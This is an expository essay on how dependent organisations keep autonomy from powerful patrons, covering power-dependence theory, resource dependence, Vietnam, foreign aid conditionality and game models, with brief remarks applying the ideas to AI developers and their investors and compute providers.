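# How dependent organisations keep autonomy from a powerful patron, and what this means for AI developers

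## Patrons, clients and dependence

Many organisations depend on a stronger one to keep going. Small states take weapons and money from large ones, charities rely on grants from a foundation, and a manufacturer may sell nearly everything it makes to one buyer. Political scientists call the stronger party a patron and the dependent party a client. Dependence gives the patron influence, but clients often refuse part of what their patrons ask, sometimes without penalty. Researchers in international relations, organisation theory and economics have studied how clients do this.

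A theory of patrons and clients has to explain both why South Vietnam refused its patron and why it later gave in. In October 1972 its president, Nguyen Van Thieu, rejected the draft peace agreement that the United States had negotiated with North Vietnam. Washington did not sign that autumn, even though Thieu's army depended on American money and weapons to keep fighting, which on a simple view of power left him unable to refuse. He gave way only in January 1973, after President Nixon told him that the United States would sign without him if necessary and would cut off aid if he held out.

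A patron supplies something the client needs and expects compliance or some other return. The client depends on the patron but remains a separate organisation with its own aims. "Client" does not mean customer here, and the client is often the seller. For example, a defence contractor that depends on orders from one ministry for its survival is that ministry's client.

Patronage is easy to confuse with alliance, ordinary trade and outright control. Allies of roughly equal strength also supply each other with things they need, but neither can hurt the other much more than it would hurt itself. In an ordinary sale both sides can go elsewhere, and neither owes the other anything once the buyer has paid. A sale starts to turn into patronage when one side has nowhere else to go and the other begins to expect something besides the price. A parent company owns its subsidiary and can replace its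 directors, so the subsidiary can refuse only as long as the parent tolerates it. A colony is in much the same position with the state that rules it, whereas a client state has its own government with a recognised right to refuse. Many real cases fall in between. For example, an investor with most of the votes in a company is closer to a parent than to a patron, whatever the two call themselves.

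### Where the idea came from

Anthropologists had done most of the work on the patron-client model before *Patron-Client Politics and Political Change in Southeast Asia* (Scott, 1972) applied it to national politics. *Social Theory and the Sociology of Clientelism* (Newman, 2025) quotes Scott's definition of this tie between two people as a "largely instrumental friendship" in which someone of higher status uses influence and resources to protect or benefit someone of lower status, who gives general support and personal services in return. A landowner who carries a peasant family through a bad harvest would be a typical patron. The peasant's support is "general" in that it is owed whenever the landowner wants it, rather than as a set return for each favour, and nobody has written down in advance what it will involve.

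Newman finds the same features in most later definitions: the tie is informal, both sides give something, and one side ranks above the other. Newman also cites the political scientist Carl Landé, who held that such ties can exist at any level from individuals to nation states. Of the three features, informality fits larger bodies least well, because states sign treaties and companies sign contracts. Even so, much of what a patron expects may never be written into these agreements.

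Scholars disagree about whether clients do well or badly out of patronage. The patron mostly gives material help and the client mostly gives labour or loyalty, and there is no common unit for comparing them. Marxist writers see exploitation, while followers of the sociologist Émile Durkheim see a bond that benefits both sides. Newman proposes that clientelism typically begins when the weaker party asks for a patron. One Marxist argument in Newman's survey is useful whichever side is right. A lord who guarantees a peasant's subsistence also secures the lord's own position, because that position depends on having peasants.

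### Emerson's equation

The sociologist Richard Emerson had already built a general theory of power around that kind of two-way need. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), he objected to treating power as an attribute of a person or group. A party may dominate one neighbour and defer to another, so "X has power" is an empty statement unless we say over whom.

In Emerson's theory, A depends on B when B can help A get something that A wants. The dependence rises with how much A cares about the thing, and it falls with how available the thing is outside the relation. The cost of the alternatives counts as well. A second lender who charges twice the interest leaves a house builder still largely dependent on the original one. Power is the amount of resistance in the other party that one could potentially overcome. Put together, these give a pair of equations:

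P(AB) = D(BA)

P(BA) = D(AB)

Here P(AB) is A's power over B, and D(BA) is B's dependence on A. If A is the patron, its power over the client equals the client's dependence on it. It is easy to forget the lower equation, in which the client's power over the patron equals the patron's dependence on the client.

Thieu's case fits this fairly well. Washington wanted a settlement that Saigon had accepted, and only Saigon could agree to one, so a very dependent government had some power over its patron. Once Nixon was ready to sign alone, the United States could get most of what it wanted without Thieu, though with some embarrassment. Thieu's power weakened because the United States depended on him less.

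In Emerson's definition, power is a potential, so it becomes visible only when the patron asks for something the client does not want to do. A relation without quarrels may mean that the patron has no power, or that it has not yet asked for anything difficult. Power is also not confined to the matter on which the client depends. In Emerson's example, one person can draw another into crime because the other depends on them for love and respect. A patron that supplies money can likewise use the client's need for it to get its way on unrelated matters.

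Emerson thought that unequal relations were unstable, because a patron that uses its advantage gives the client a reason to change the relation. The client can try to need the patron less or to make the patron need it more. It can also change its own values until compliance no longer hurts, which Emerson called cost reduction, but this leaves the patron as powerful as before.

Emerson's theory specifies no units of measurement. He treated how desire and availability combine as an empirical question, and denied that there was one proper way to measure a theoretical concept. Anyone testing the theory therefore has to choose a measure, and some of the later disagreement comes from differences in that choice.

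### From people to organisations

Emerson worked mostly from research on small groups. Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, applied the same reasoning to firms, hospitals, universities and other formal organisations, and called it resource dependence theory. According to Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, Pfeffer and Salancik took their basic account of power from Emerson and added a long catalogue of ways organisations respond to dependence, such as finding a second supplier or buying the existing one. They also held that the people who run an organisation want it to survive and want to keep their own freedom of action, and will often put these aims ahead of profit.

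Pfeffer and Salancik made dependence easier to assess by splitting it up. Jaquette, in *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, a set of lecture notes, lists their three factors:

- **Importance.** This covers both how large a share of the organisation's inputs or outputs the resource makes up, and whether the organisation could carry on without it. Steel is a larger share of what a carmaker buys than of what a computer maker buys.
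- **Discretion.** The supplier must be free to decide who gets the resource and how they use it.
- **Alternatives.** The fewer other sources there are, the greater the dependence.

The main addition to Emerson's account is discretion, the supplier's freedom to withhold a resource. Every organisation needs electricity, and most have only one practical source, but Jaquette points out that the electric company cannot simply refuse to sell. A client may therefore need something desperately and still have little to fear from its supplier, provided that law or custom prevents the supplier from withholding it.

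Pfeffer and Salancik describe two studies in which dependence seems to make organisations more obliging. In Israel, managers said how much of their return they would give up to invest in a development area that the government had created. The larger the government's share of their firm's sales, the more they were willing to sacrifice. In the United States, defence contractors that depended more on the government were more likely to reply positively to women seeking employment, at a time when affirmative action law required efforts to employ them. In both cases, the government's purchases seem to have brought it some compliance on a different matter, much as Emerson would predict. These are correlations, though, and the Israeli managers were only saying what they would do. Firms that sell mainly to governments may also differ from other firms in ways that have little to do with fear of losing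 the business.

### Imbalance and mutual dependence

When two organisations depend on each other, we can ask both how unequal the two dependences are and how large they are together. Economists often cite General Motors and Fisher Body, which made car bodies. According to Davis and Cobb, General Motors could not readily get bodies in such volume anywhere else, and Fisher sold most of its output to General Motors, so each could do the other great harm.

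Suppose we compare the dependence of a charity partly funded by grants from a large foundation with that of a parts maker that supplies a carmaker, using invented scores from 0 to 10.

| | Charity and foundation | Parts maker and carmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Client's dependence on patron | 5 | 9 |
| Patron's dependence on client | 1 | 5 |
| Power imbalance (difference) | 4 | 4 |
| Mutual dependence (sum) | 6 | 14 |

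The two relations are equally imbalanced but otherwise very different. If the foundation falls out with the charity, it loses one grantee among many, whereas if the carmaker falls out with the parts maker, its assembly line stops. The parts maker needs the carmaker more than the charity needs the foundation, but it also has far more to bargain with. Emerson had made the same point with what he called cohesion, the average of the two dependences. Even when two parties depend strongly and equally on each other, each can exert great control over the other.

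The choice of measure matters even in this small example. Wu and colleagues note that researchers following this approach measure imbalance as the ratio of the stronger party's power to the weaker party's. By that measure, the charity's relation is much more lopsided than the other, at 5 to 1 compared with 1.8 to 1.

Pfeffer and Salancik combined power imbalance and mutual dependence in one concept, interdependence. Casciaro and Piskorski (2005), in *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint absorption*, argued that this was a mistake because the two have opposite effects on whether an organisation can absorb the party that constrains it. Their study of mergers and acquisitions between US public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000 found that mutual dependence drove mergers and power imbalance hindered them.

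The result about imbalance makes sense because both firms must agree to a merger. The weaker firm has good reason to want one, since it would end its exposure. As Davis and Cobb explain the argument, the stronger firm holds back because it would lose the advantages of being stronger. It already gets good terms from its dependent partner and would have to give something up to bring that partner inside. When both firms are heavily exposed to each other, both have a reason to agree.

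Davis and Cobb criticise the older evidence in this field because researchers measured industries and drew conclusions about firms. For example, Pfeffer and Salancik reported patterns in how competitors share directors, although US law has forbidden competitors to do so since 1914. The industry categories were probably too broad. "Chemicals" included makers of drugs, soap, perfume and paint. Casciaro and Piskorski's finding also concerns relations between industries, so a particular pair of firms may behave differently.

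A later synthesis limits how far this result extends. *Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory*, by Drees and Heugens, pooled 147 studies of shared directors, alliances, joint ventures, in-house production and mergers. Across all of these together, power imbalance and mutual dependence had the same average correlation with the formation of an arrangement, 0.10. The opposite effects may still hold for mergers, because a firm that will not merge with its dependant may be willing to sign an alliance with it, but they are not a general law of dependence. The correlation is also small, so dependence is only one of many influences on what organisations do with each other.

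A further study, by Piskorski and Casciaro, suggests why a patron might not press its advantage even when it could. They argue that unequal power raises questions of fairness, so the parties deal with each other less often and gain less in total. This loss grows faster as mutual dependence rises. Suppose equal partners would each get 50 from a total gain of 100. A dominant partner that takes 70 per cent of a total reduced to 60 gets only 42. Profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992 support the prediction that, beyond a certain level of mutual dependence, the stronger side does worse than it would in an equal relationship.

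A patron can drop a client that wants to remain a separate body, or take it over, and the conditions that protect the client from one tend to expose it to the other. The foundation has little reason to take over the charity, since it can get most of what it wants by asking, but it also has little reason to go on paying if the charity becomes difficult. The carmaker cannot do without the parts maker, so the parts maker can refuse many of its demands. But that gives the carmaker a strong reason to buy the parts maker and end the refusals. General Motors bought the whole of Fisher Body in 1926. This inference goes somewhat beyond what Casciaro and Piskorski tested, since they studied who merges and not who refuses. It also assumes that the patron is free to buy the client, which competition law or the client's own ownership rules may prevent.

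An organisation can stay separate while keeping close ties to others. In Drees and Heugens's data, organisations with more alliances and shared directors also had more autonomy, while mergers and joint ventures made no significant difference to it.

Companies that develop large AI models have several kinds of patron. A compute provider supplies the chips or cloud capacity for training and running the models. Investors pay for this until the models earn enough to cover it. A government may be a large customer, and it also supplies permits, export licences and legal protection, which no company can sell. The same company can be both compute provider and investor, so a developer may depend on one patron for much of its money and most of its computing capacity.

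## What counts as autonomy, and how to tell it from agreement

Autonomy is a client's ability to act on its own judgment when the patron wants something else. A client can have this ability even in years when the two never disagree, just as power in Emerson's theory exists before anyone uses it. Autonomy also comes in degrees and varies by subject. For example, a small state may let its patron choose its air defences and still run its courts as it pleases.

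Political scientists who study government agencies disagree about whether the definition of autonomy should require conflict. Carpenter (2001), in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, held that an agency is autonomous when it acts on its own wishes and politicians defer to it although they would prefer something else. Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon, in *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy*, object that such an agency would lose its autonomy as soon as it persuaded the politicians. In their view, an agency is autonomous if it formed its goals by a process that could have led it to different ones, and if it can carry them out without others vetoing, reversing or punishing what it does. That seems right for clients too, although Caughey and colleagues concede that an outsider may be unable to observe autonomy without a disagreement.

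They also treat autonomy as a property of the whole agency, so an agency that ignores Congress because an interest group has captured it does not score highly. Clients often have several patrons, so it is more useful to say which one a client is autonomous from. But the whole-agency view still matters, because a client may defy one patron to obey another.

An organisation can be legally independent without being autonomous. In the late nineteenth century the US Interior Department controlled vast public lands and paid out billions of dollars in pensions to Civil War veterans, yet Carpenter calls it perhaps the feeblest agency in American government before the New Deal. On pensions it did what congressional Republicans and the main veterans' organisation wanted. The distinction is roughly the one between formal authority (the recognised right to decide) and real authority (effective control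 over the decision).

Influence over the patron is also different from autonomy. Gifford Pinchot, chief forester in the Agriculture Department, had both. In 1905 he used influence to change what members of Congress wanted, persuading them, against the wishes of the Speaker of the House, to transfer the national forest reserves from Interior to Agriculture. He then exercised autonomy by charging loggers, miners and ranchers fees that Congress had never envisaged in the 1905 act, and angry politicians did little more than complain. One often helps to produce the other, but an adviser has a good deal of influence and no autonomy if the patron usually takes the advice and the adviser obeys whenever it does not.

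Agreement is the hardest of the three to separate from autonomy. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, discuss the political theorist Brian Barry's argument that someone who gets what they want because a powerful friend wants it too is lucky, not powerful. If Mexico's interests match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, the match makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica, not more powerful. The rational choice theorist Keith Dowding turned this into a thought experiment in which everything in the world stays the same except what the other actors want, and we ask how likely an actor would be to get its way by acting. A client that does well only while its patron happens to agree would fail in most of the resulting worlds.

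Lukes and Haglund reply that chance is a poor explanation when someone's interests match the outcome year after year. They were writing about business and government, but the point matters for clients, because long agreement with a patron may result from dependence. Dowding's experiment changes what everyone else wants but not what the actor wants, so it cannot detect a client that has learned to want what its patron wants. Emerson had listed such learning as one way to make dependence less painful.

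### Why conduct misleads

An agency that always obeys is never punished, so it looks the same as one that nobody can control. Caughey and colleagues raise this objection to much of the research on agencies, and it applies equally to clients.

Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, imagine an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt or be shot. The man halts. If he did so out of fear, the sentry exercised power over him. But he may be a trained soldier who would have halted for an unarmed sentry, in which case the gun made no difference. They define a power relation as one that exists only when two parties conflict over values or action, one complies, and the one who complies fears losing something he values more than what he would gain by defiance.

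A client may also do what it expects its patron to want before the patron asks, which is called anticipatory compliance. It is a case of what the political scientist Carl Friedrich called the rule of anticipated reactions, that people adjust what they do to the reaction they expect from others (*Man and His Government*, 1963, which has a chapter on the rule). The client can guess wrong. Bachrach and Baratz describe people who grudgingly conform and later find that they misread the other party's wishes, or that it never intended to punish them. A patron can therefore receive obedience that it did not want and does not know about.

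Patrons also anticipate reactions. In Bachrach and Baratz's example, a president sends Congress only bills that most members will like, and Congress passes them all. This does not show that the president has power over Congress. Likewise, a patron whose client has granted every request may have learned what not to ask for, in which case the client's record of compliance is a sign of its autonomy.

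The patron may also have chosen a client that already agreed with it. The "ally principle" in research on delegation predicts that politicians will generally delegate more to an agency the closer its preferences are to their own. Similarly, a foundation that funds only charities it agrees with will seldom have to pressure them. These charities haven't given way on anything, but the foundation has still affected which charities can afford to operate. We can't tell from such a charity's record how it would behave if the foundation changed its mind. An AI developer that has never quarrelled with its main investor over a safety decision could be in any of these positions.

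Research on votes at the United Nations shows how hard it is to tell compliance from agreement. Weak states that traded with a dominant state and received aid from it tended to vote with it, and researchers interpreted the votes as compliance in return for these benefits. *Consensus or compliance* (Moon, 1985) reanalysed the data and described the pattern as "constrained consensus". Dependence had changed politics inside the weak states, so their governments agreed with the dominant state without bargaining. When their foreign policy did change, it changed with the regime. If Moon is right, dependence explains many of these votes even though the governments were not giving in to pressure.

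### Issues that nobody raises

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz noted that sociologists studying American towns kept finding that a few people held power, while political scientists kept finding that many did. They thought that anyone who looked only at open decisions would miss part of the answer. Their later article describes "nondecision-making", in which a community's values, rules and existing power relations keep a grievance from ever becoming an issue. In one small town, school administrators kept quiet about their grievances because they knew that rural values prevailed and that the town settled its business by unanimous vote.

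The sociologist Steven Lukes went further in *Power* (1974), where he argued that power can also shape what people want, so that they have no grievance even in private. His main evidence comes from Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring cities in Indiana that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, and Gary only in 1962. US Steel had built and dominated Gary, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies. US Steel's executives in Gary would agree that the pollution was terrible and then do nothing, and one campaigner thought that an open fight might have achieved more. Crenson concluded that US Steel's reputation for power was enough to keep the issue from being raised for years.

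Gary also had a strong party organisation, and East Chicago did not, so the comparison does not isolate the company's effect. Crenson interviewed political leaders in 51 cities and found that pollution tended to do badly as an issue where industry had a reputation for power. Strong parties usually held the issue back too, but they improved its chances where industry had that reputation. If Gary fit this pattern, its party should have helped the issue, which leaves the company as the better explanation of the delay.

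Critics thought the approach was unworkable. Nelson Polsby pointed out that infinitely many things fail to happen, and that outsiders who choose which ones matter will bias their results. Raymond Wolfinger added that when people do not act as a theory of their interests predicts, either someone has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and we cannot tell which. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, complained that the word "nondecision" covers both deliberate covert control and a general bias that nobody directs.

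Lukes answers that power may have been exercised even when that is hard to prove. But he accepts that anyone alleging this sort of power must give grounds for thinking that people would otherwise have acted differently, and must identify how the powerful party prevented it. In Gary the grounds are easy to accept, because most people would not want to be poisoned. It is much harder to say what a client government or a charity would have wanted.

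### A test in four steps

These arguments suggest a test for a particular client, patron and issue:

1. Find a matter on which the two want different things.
2. Show that the patron made its wish known.
3. Record what the client did.
4. Ask what the client would have done without the dependence.

The best evidence that the client and the patron wanted different things is a record of the client's view from before it knew the patron's. If they wanted the same thing, the test can't show whether the client has autonomy. This step also misses clients of the kind Moon describes, whose dependence has already changed what they want.

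The second step rules out accidents. Bachrach and Baratz note that a sentry has no power over a deaf intruder, and similarly a client that never heard a request has not refused it. An investigator should also find out how much the patron cared. Anticipatory compliance always fails this step because the patron has not asked for anything. That doesn't show the patron had no influence, so the investigator should next find out what the client thought the patron wanted.

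A record of what the client did has to continue after the decision. Caughey and colleagues distinguish preventing an action, reversing it and punishing it, and they measure how long a decision stands before someone overturns it. A refusal that is overturned after a week is weak evidence of autonomy. Even a complete record doesn't establish why the client acted as it did.

The last step is the most difficult. A charity might not exist without its main funder, so we should ask what it would have done if another funder had offered the same money and had no view on the matter. If the charity would have acted differently, dependence made the difference. If it would have acted the same way, the patron may still have had power, because some actions have two causes that are each sufficient, as Lukes discusses. A client may comply both because it wants to and because it is afraid. Removing the fear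 would then change nothing, even though fear alone would have been enough to make it comply. If the client refused, we should also ask whether another patron was behind the refusal.

People may not know why they comply, so asking them is of limited help. Bachrach and Baratz give the example of a young man who obeys a rich uncle, perhaps from admiration or perhaps for the inheritance, and who may be unable to say honestly which. They recommend inferring motives from detailed observation of the situation, as courts infer intent.

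### Four charities

Suppose a foundation pays most of the budget of four charities, each with clinics in the city and the countryside. The foundation thinks rural clinics are a poor use of money.

| | Open refusal | Silent obedience | Shared aims | Refusal the patron did not mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different wishes? | Yes | Yes, in private | No | Yes, but the foundation cares little |
| Wish made known? | Yes, with a threat to cut the grant | No | Yes | Yes, in a routine letter |
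| What did the charity do? | Kept its rural clinics | Closed them | Closed them | Kept them |
| And without the dependence? | Kept them | Kept them | Closed them | Kept them |
| Result | Autonomy on this matter | Anticipatory compliance | No result | Weak evidence of autonomy |

If we went by conduct alone, we would call two of these charities defiant and two obedient. The charity that refused openly did so under threat, which shows that it could act on its own judgment even when that was likely to cost it money. The one that ignored a routine letter was under no pressure, so we don't know whether it would have done the same if threatened.

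A researcher would be able to tell the two refusals apart from the foundation's own files. They might show whether anyone proposed cutting the grant, or what the foundation offered in return for closing the clinics. It would also help to know how the foundation treated other charities that refused the same request. Abandoned drafts could show requests that the foundation dropped because it expected a refusal.

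For the two closures, the charities' records matter more. Board minutes from before the first grant would show whether a charity already wanted to leave the countryside. If it did, the foundation may have picked it for that reason. The silently obedient charity's records might show that it planned to keep the clinics and dropped the plan after someone mentioned the foundation. Such records may not exist, since people who guess at a funder's wishes have reason not to write the guess down.

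When papers are missing, a change in how dependent an organisation is can provide evidence instead. If both charities received large bequests, the one that had silently obeyed might reopen its clinics while the other left them closed. Lukes recommends looking at such moments, when power over people relaxes, and cites the behaviour of Czechs in 1968. He calls this evidence instructive but not conclusive. A charity that closed its clinics out of fear might still not reopen them, because its staff may have left and its buildings may be gone.

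A change in what the patron wants can also help distinguish autonomy from agreement. *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (Weingast and Moran, 1982) studied the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, which many people in the 1970s thought was out of control. Congress seldom held hearings on it, but Weingast and Moran pointed out that hearings would be just as rare if the commission was already doing what Congress wanted. After the 1976 election, the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it lost nearly all its members, and only two of the six who sat in 1977 had been there the year before. Weingast and Moran measured support for consumer activism by senators' ratings from a liberal campaign group. The subcommittee's average fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. The commission continued its activist cases until Congress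 held hostile hearings in 1979 and then halted the most controversial cases.

Weingast and Moran read the earlier harmony as congressional control. They estimate that from 1964 to 1976 the commission brought a larger share of its cases under a newer consumer law, on truth in lending, when the subcommittee was more activist. But shared aims would produce much the same pattern. Michael Pertschuk, who became the commission's chairman in 1977, had been chief of staff of the Senate committee and had written much of the law that the commission enforced. If the commission had only been obeying, it should have changed course when the subcommittee did, but it was slow to do so. Weingast and Moran attribute the delay to cases already under way and perhaps to Pertschuk's stubbornness, which is hard to reconcile with simple obedience.

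## When a threat to withdraw support is believable

In the example of the four charities, one kept its rural clinics even though the foundation threatened to cut its grant. The charity may have been ready to lose the money, or it may have doubted that the foundation would follow through. If the charity was well known, ruining it could have embarrassed the foundation more than a few unwanted clinics did. A threat is credible when carrying it out would be worthwhile for whoever makes it, and a patron can pay for nearly everything its client does and still not find it worthwhile to withdraw the money.

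*Power Analysis and World Politics* (Baldwin, 1979) called the failure of strong states to get their way the "paradox of unrealized power". Baldwin put more weight on the difficulty of using the same resources for different purposes than on a common explanation, that strong states lack the skill or will to use what they have. Resources useful for one purpose are often useless for another, like a great bridge hand in a game of poker. American money could keep Thieu's army fighting, but it was much less useful for making Thieu sign a peace agreement, because the US could only use it for that by cutting it off, and then the army might have collapsed.

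### A game in three steps

Suppose a patron supports a government against a rebellion, and wants it to dismiss some corrupt generals. The patron can demand the dismissals or keep quiet. If it demands them, the government can comply or refuse. If the government refuses, the patron can cut off its support or continue it. The numbers here are illustrative, and higher ones are better.

| Outcome | Patron | Client |
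|---|---|---|
| Patron keeps quiet | 5 | 10 |
| Client complies | 10 | 6 |
| Client refuses, patron continues | 4 | 10 |
| Client refuses, patron cuts | 1 | 0 |

We solve the game backwards, because each choice depends on what the other side will do next. After a refusal, the patron continues its support, because continuing is worth 4 to it and cutting is worth only 1, since the rebels might then win. The client expects this, so it would refuse a demand and get 10 rather than comply and get 6. The patron expects an open refusal, which would leave it with 4, while staying silent is worth 5. It therefore makes no demand, and the generals keep their jobs.

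If support stops, the client loses 10 and the patron loses only 3. By Emerson's equations the patron has far more power, yet it can't get the client to dismiss a few generals. The patron compares cutting off support with tolerating the refusal, and the client only has to know which of those the patron prefers, so neither side's decision depends on which of them would lose more.

Now suppose the patron finds someone else who could fight the rebels nearly as well. This raises its value of cutting support from 1 to 4.5, so it would rather cut than continue. The client now gets 6 if it complies and 0 if it refuses, so it complies, although it needs the support no more than before. Thieu's position changed in much the same way once Nixon was ready to sign alone.

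A real client won't know the patron's numbers. If it thinks the chance of a cut-off is p, refusing is worth 10 × (1 − p) on average, so it complies when p is above 0.4. A very dependent client may therefore give way to a threat that is probably a bluff. But if dismissing the generals would provoke a coup, complying might be worth only 1, and the client would hold out until p passed 0.9. (The client might also agree and then do nothing, which this game leaves out.)

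### Repeated dealings, reputation and smaller cuts

A patron that expects to deal with the client for years has a reason to carry out a threat at a loss. In the original game, cutting costs the patron 3 this year. Suppose a one-year cut would make the client comply in every later year, so that the patron gets 10 each time instead of 4. Let d be the weight it gives to next year compared with this one, with the year after that counting d², and so on. Cutting is worthwhile if

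6 × (d + d² + d³ + …) > 3

which is true whenever d is greater than one third. Most patrons probably care about next year at least that much, and a client that knows this may comply before any cut.

This calculation assumes that the client would survive the cut, which the patron doubts during a war. It also assumes that neither side knows when the relationship will end. If both sides know that aid stops after five years, the patron has no reason to punish a refusal in the fifth. The client will then refuse in the fifth year whatever happened in the fourth, so punishing a refusal in the fourth gains nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

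Cutting support to one client may also make others more compliant. If ten other clients see the cut and each becomes 10 percentage points more likely to grant a demand worth 6, the patron gains 6 on average, which more than covers its loss. France seems to have acted on this logic in Africa. Stone (2004) recalls in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* that Charles de Gaulle cut all aid to Guinea when it rejected his plan for relations with the former colonies, while Senegal and Ivory Coast stayed loyal and received disproportionate shares of French aid. But concern for reputation can also make a threat less believable, because clients that see a patron drop another client may conclude that it abandons its friends. American officials often gave this as a reason for staying in Vietnam.

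The patron may do better by withholding only part of its support, since it then saves money without destroying the client. Suppose the results after a refusal are as follows.

| Share withheld | Patron | Client |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 10 |
| A quarter | 4.2 | 8 |
| Half | 4.5 | 5 |
| All | 1 | 0 |

The patron's best reply to a refusal is now to withhold half. That would leave the client with 5, so it prefers to comply and get 6. If the patron's best reply had been to withhold a quarter, the client would have refused. Threatening a partial cut therefore works only if the cut is small enough for the patron to want to make it and large enough to outweigh the client's cost of complying. There may be no such amount.

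American aid to Pakistan after 2001 seems to have fallen outside this range. The political scientist Walter Ladwig, interviewed in Good Authority's *The U.S. needs a new approach to counterinsurgency* (2016), says that in 2009 only about 10 per cent of military aid depended on compliance with American goals, which was too little to make Pakistan act. In 2011 Congress put conditions on all but humanitarian aid. But the conditions were so broad that officials could always point to some progress, and the Obama administration cited national security to avoid suspending the money.

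### What small allies can do

In *The Big Influence of Small Allies* (1971), the political scientist Robert Keohane described three ways weaker allies got what they wanted from the United States. They could bargain formally, government to government. They could build ties with a particular part of the American government, such as a military service that wanted bases on their soil. Or they could appeal to American interest groups and public opinion.

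Fifty years later, James (2021), in *Influencing the United States*, revised Keohane's list and looked at the question from the allies' side. The new list has three groups:

- bargaining
- lobbying, which may be direct, indirect or through a diaspora
- bonding, which may be political or institutional

Institutional bonding seems similar to the ties with particular agencies that Keohane describes. James also asks whether the effort is worth it for the ally, since each tactic has drawbacks.

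In the game, lobbying and bonding mostly affect the last step. An ally with friends in the Pentagon or Congress has made sure that cutting it off will hurt someone who helps make the decision. But the same tactics can succeed in one case and fail in another. An article from the Cato Institute compares Libya, where a British and French media and diplomatic campaign helped draw a sceptical Obama administration into intervening, with Syria, where Saudi and Turkish officials tried many of the same methods and largely failed.

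A client can also gain leverage from its own weakness. A threat to withhold aid is more believable when the client government could survive a year without it than when it would fall within weeks, because if it fell, the patron would lose whatever it was paying for. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that weakness is often strength in bargaining. Weakness helps only when the patron minds losing the client, so a bankrupt charity has no leverage over a funder that would be glad to see it close. When the patron does mind, the client has an incentive to stay weak. An army that learned to fight without American help, for example, would make it easier for the United States to carry out a threat to withdraw that help.

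A threat to withdraw support is also less believable when the patron has already invested heavily. The money is gone either way, but it may have built airfields and trained troops that the patron would lose along with the client, and the leaders who approved it have tied their reputations to the client's success. Ladwig notes that if an American president says on television that a government's survival is vital, that government is unlikely to believe a later threat to cut its aid. The US military's 2006 field manual on counterinsurgency nevertheless advised strong public statements of support for the local government. A patron can lose leverage by giving more, particularly if it pays in advance and has little left to withhold.

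### The Samaritan's dilemma

Some patrons keep paying because they care what happens to the client. The economist James Buchanan analysed this problem in *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975, reprinted in 2025), where a helper, the Samaritan, gives help that removes the recipient's reason to make an effort. The table ranks the four outcomes for each side from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the Samaritan's ranking first.

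| | Recipient works | Recipient does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritan helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Samaritan does not help | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The Samaritan does better by helping, whether or not the recipient works. A recipient who knows this does better by not working. The Samaritan then gets a payoff of 3 and the recipient gets 4, although the Samaritan would have preferred to help someone who worked. Buchanan called this the active dilemma. In the passive version, the Samaritan would rather not help a recipient who works, but still can't bear to refuse one who doesn't. The recipient can then get help by refusing to work before the Samaritan decides. According to ProMarket, Buchanan's essay was partly about "strategic courage", which here means being willing to let someone suffer now to change what they expect later.

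A patron that pays only because it fears losing an ally can be caught in the Samaritan's dilemma just as a kind one can. Dughera and Marciano note in *Altruism and Strategic Courage* that Buchanan assumed nothing about the Samaritan's motives. In their version of the model, altruism alone does not produce the dilemma, and they have to add the Samaritan's displeasure at helping someone who gives nothing back.

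Another objection is that nothing has gone wrong. *Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* argues that the outcome is efficient in the economists' sense, meaning that no change would help one side without hurting the other. This is true of the table above, where the Samaritan would gain and the recipient would lose if the recipient started working. On this view, the patron just gets less from the relationship than it would like.

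### Why donors keep paying

Foreign aid is the best test of these ideas because donors write down their conditions and record what they pay. Berlinschi (2014) cites a 1992 World Bank review in which borrowers met about half of their loan conditions, yet the Bank released nearly all the money. If a borrower gets paid either way, its need for the money gives it no reason to comply.

The economist Jakob Svensson has offered two explanations. *When is foreign aid policy credible* (Svensson 1997) develops a version of the Samaritan's dilemma, in which donors give more where people are poorer, and governments that expect this have less reason to reduce poverty. Conditions on aid would help only if the donor could bind itself to pay more when things went well than when they went badly. One solution in the model is for the donor to hand part of its budget to an agency that cares less about poverty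 and so would find it easier to refuse aid.

The second explanation is that the donor's own staff have little reason to withhold aid. According to *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (Svensson 2006), donors usually decide first how much each country will get and later whether to release it. By then they typically have nothing else to spend the money on, and unspent funds may lead to a smaller budget the next year. In many country departments of Sida, the Swedish aid agency, as much as 40 per cent of the year's spending came in the last two months. Only 2 per cent of the Sida staff interviewed thought promotions depended on how well a person's past projects had performed.

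If this is right, payment should depend little on what the recipient does. Svensson tested that on about 200 structural adjustment programmes, which lend money in return for economic reforms. The share of the promised money that donors paid out was uncorrelated with whether the government carried out the reforms. This fits both the budget explanation and the compassion one, since a donor moved by need would also pay whether or not the reforms happened.

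Svensson (2003), in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work*, proposed that donors promise a sum to a group of countries and divide it according to how each performs. Suppose a donor has 200 for two countries. If it has promised 100 to each, any money it withholds from one goes unused. If the two compete for the whole 200, it can give that money to the other, which makes withholding much more attractive when the time comes to pay. However, the recipients might collude, and aid managers might resist having to make harder choices.

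Credibility may also be only part of the problem. Bourguignon and Gunning (2016) list it alongside three other constraints on donors: governments can divert aid or ignore the reforms, donors compete with each other, and monitoring is expensive. Dollar and Svensson, in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes*, studied 220 programmes and found that success depended on politics inside the borrowing country. After accounting for the way donors adjust their effort to how a programme is going, they found that this effort made no difference. But if donors rarely enforced their conditions, these programmes provide little evidence of what enforcement would have achieved.

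### Borrowers with influential friends

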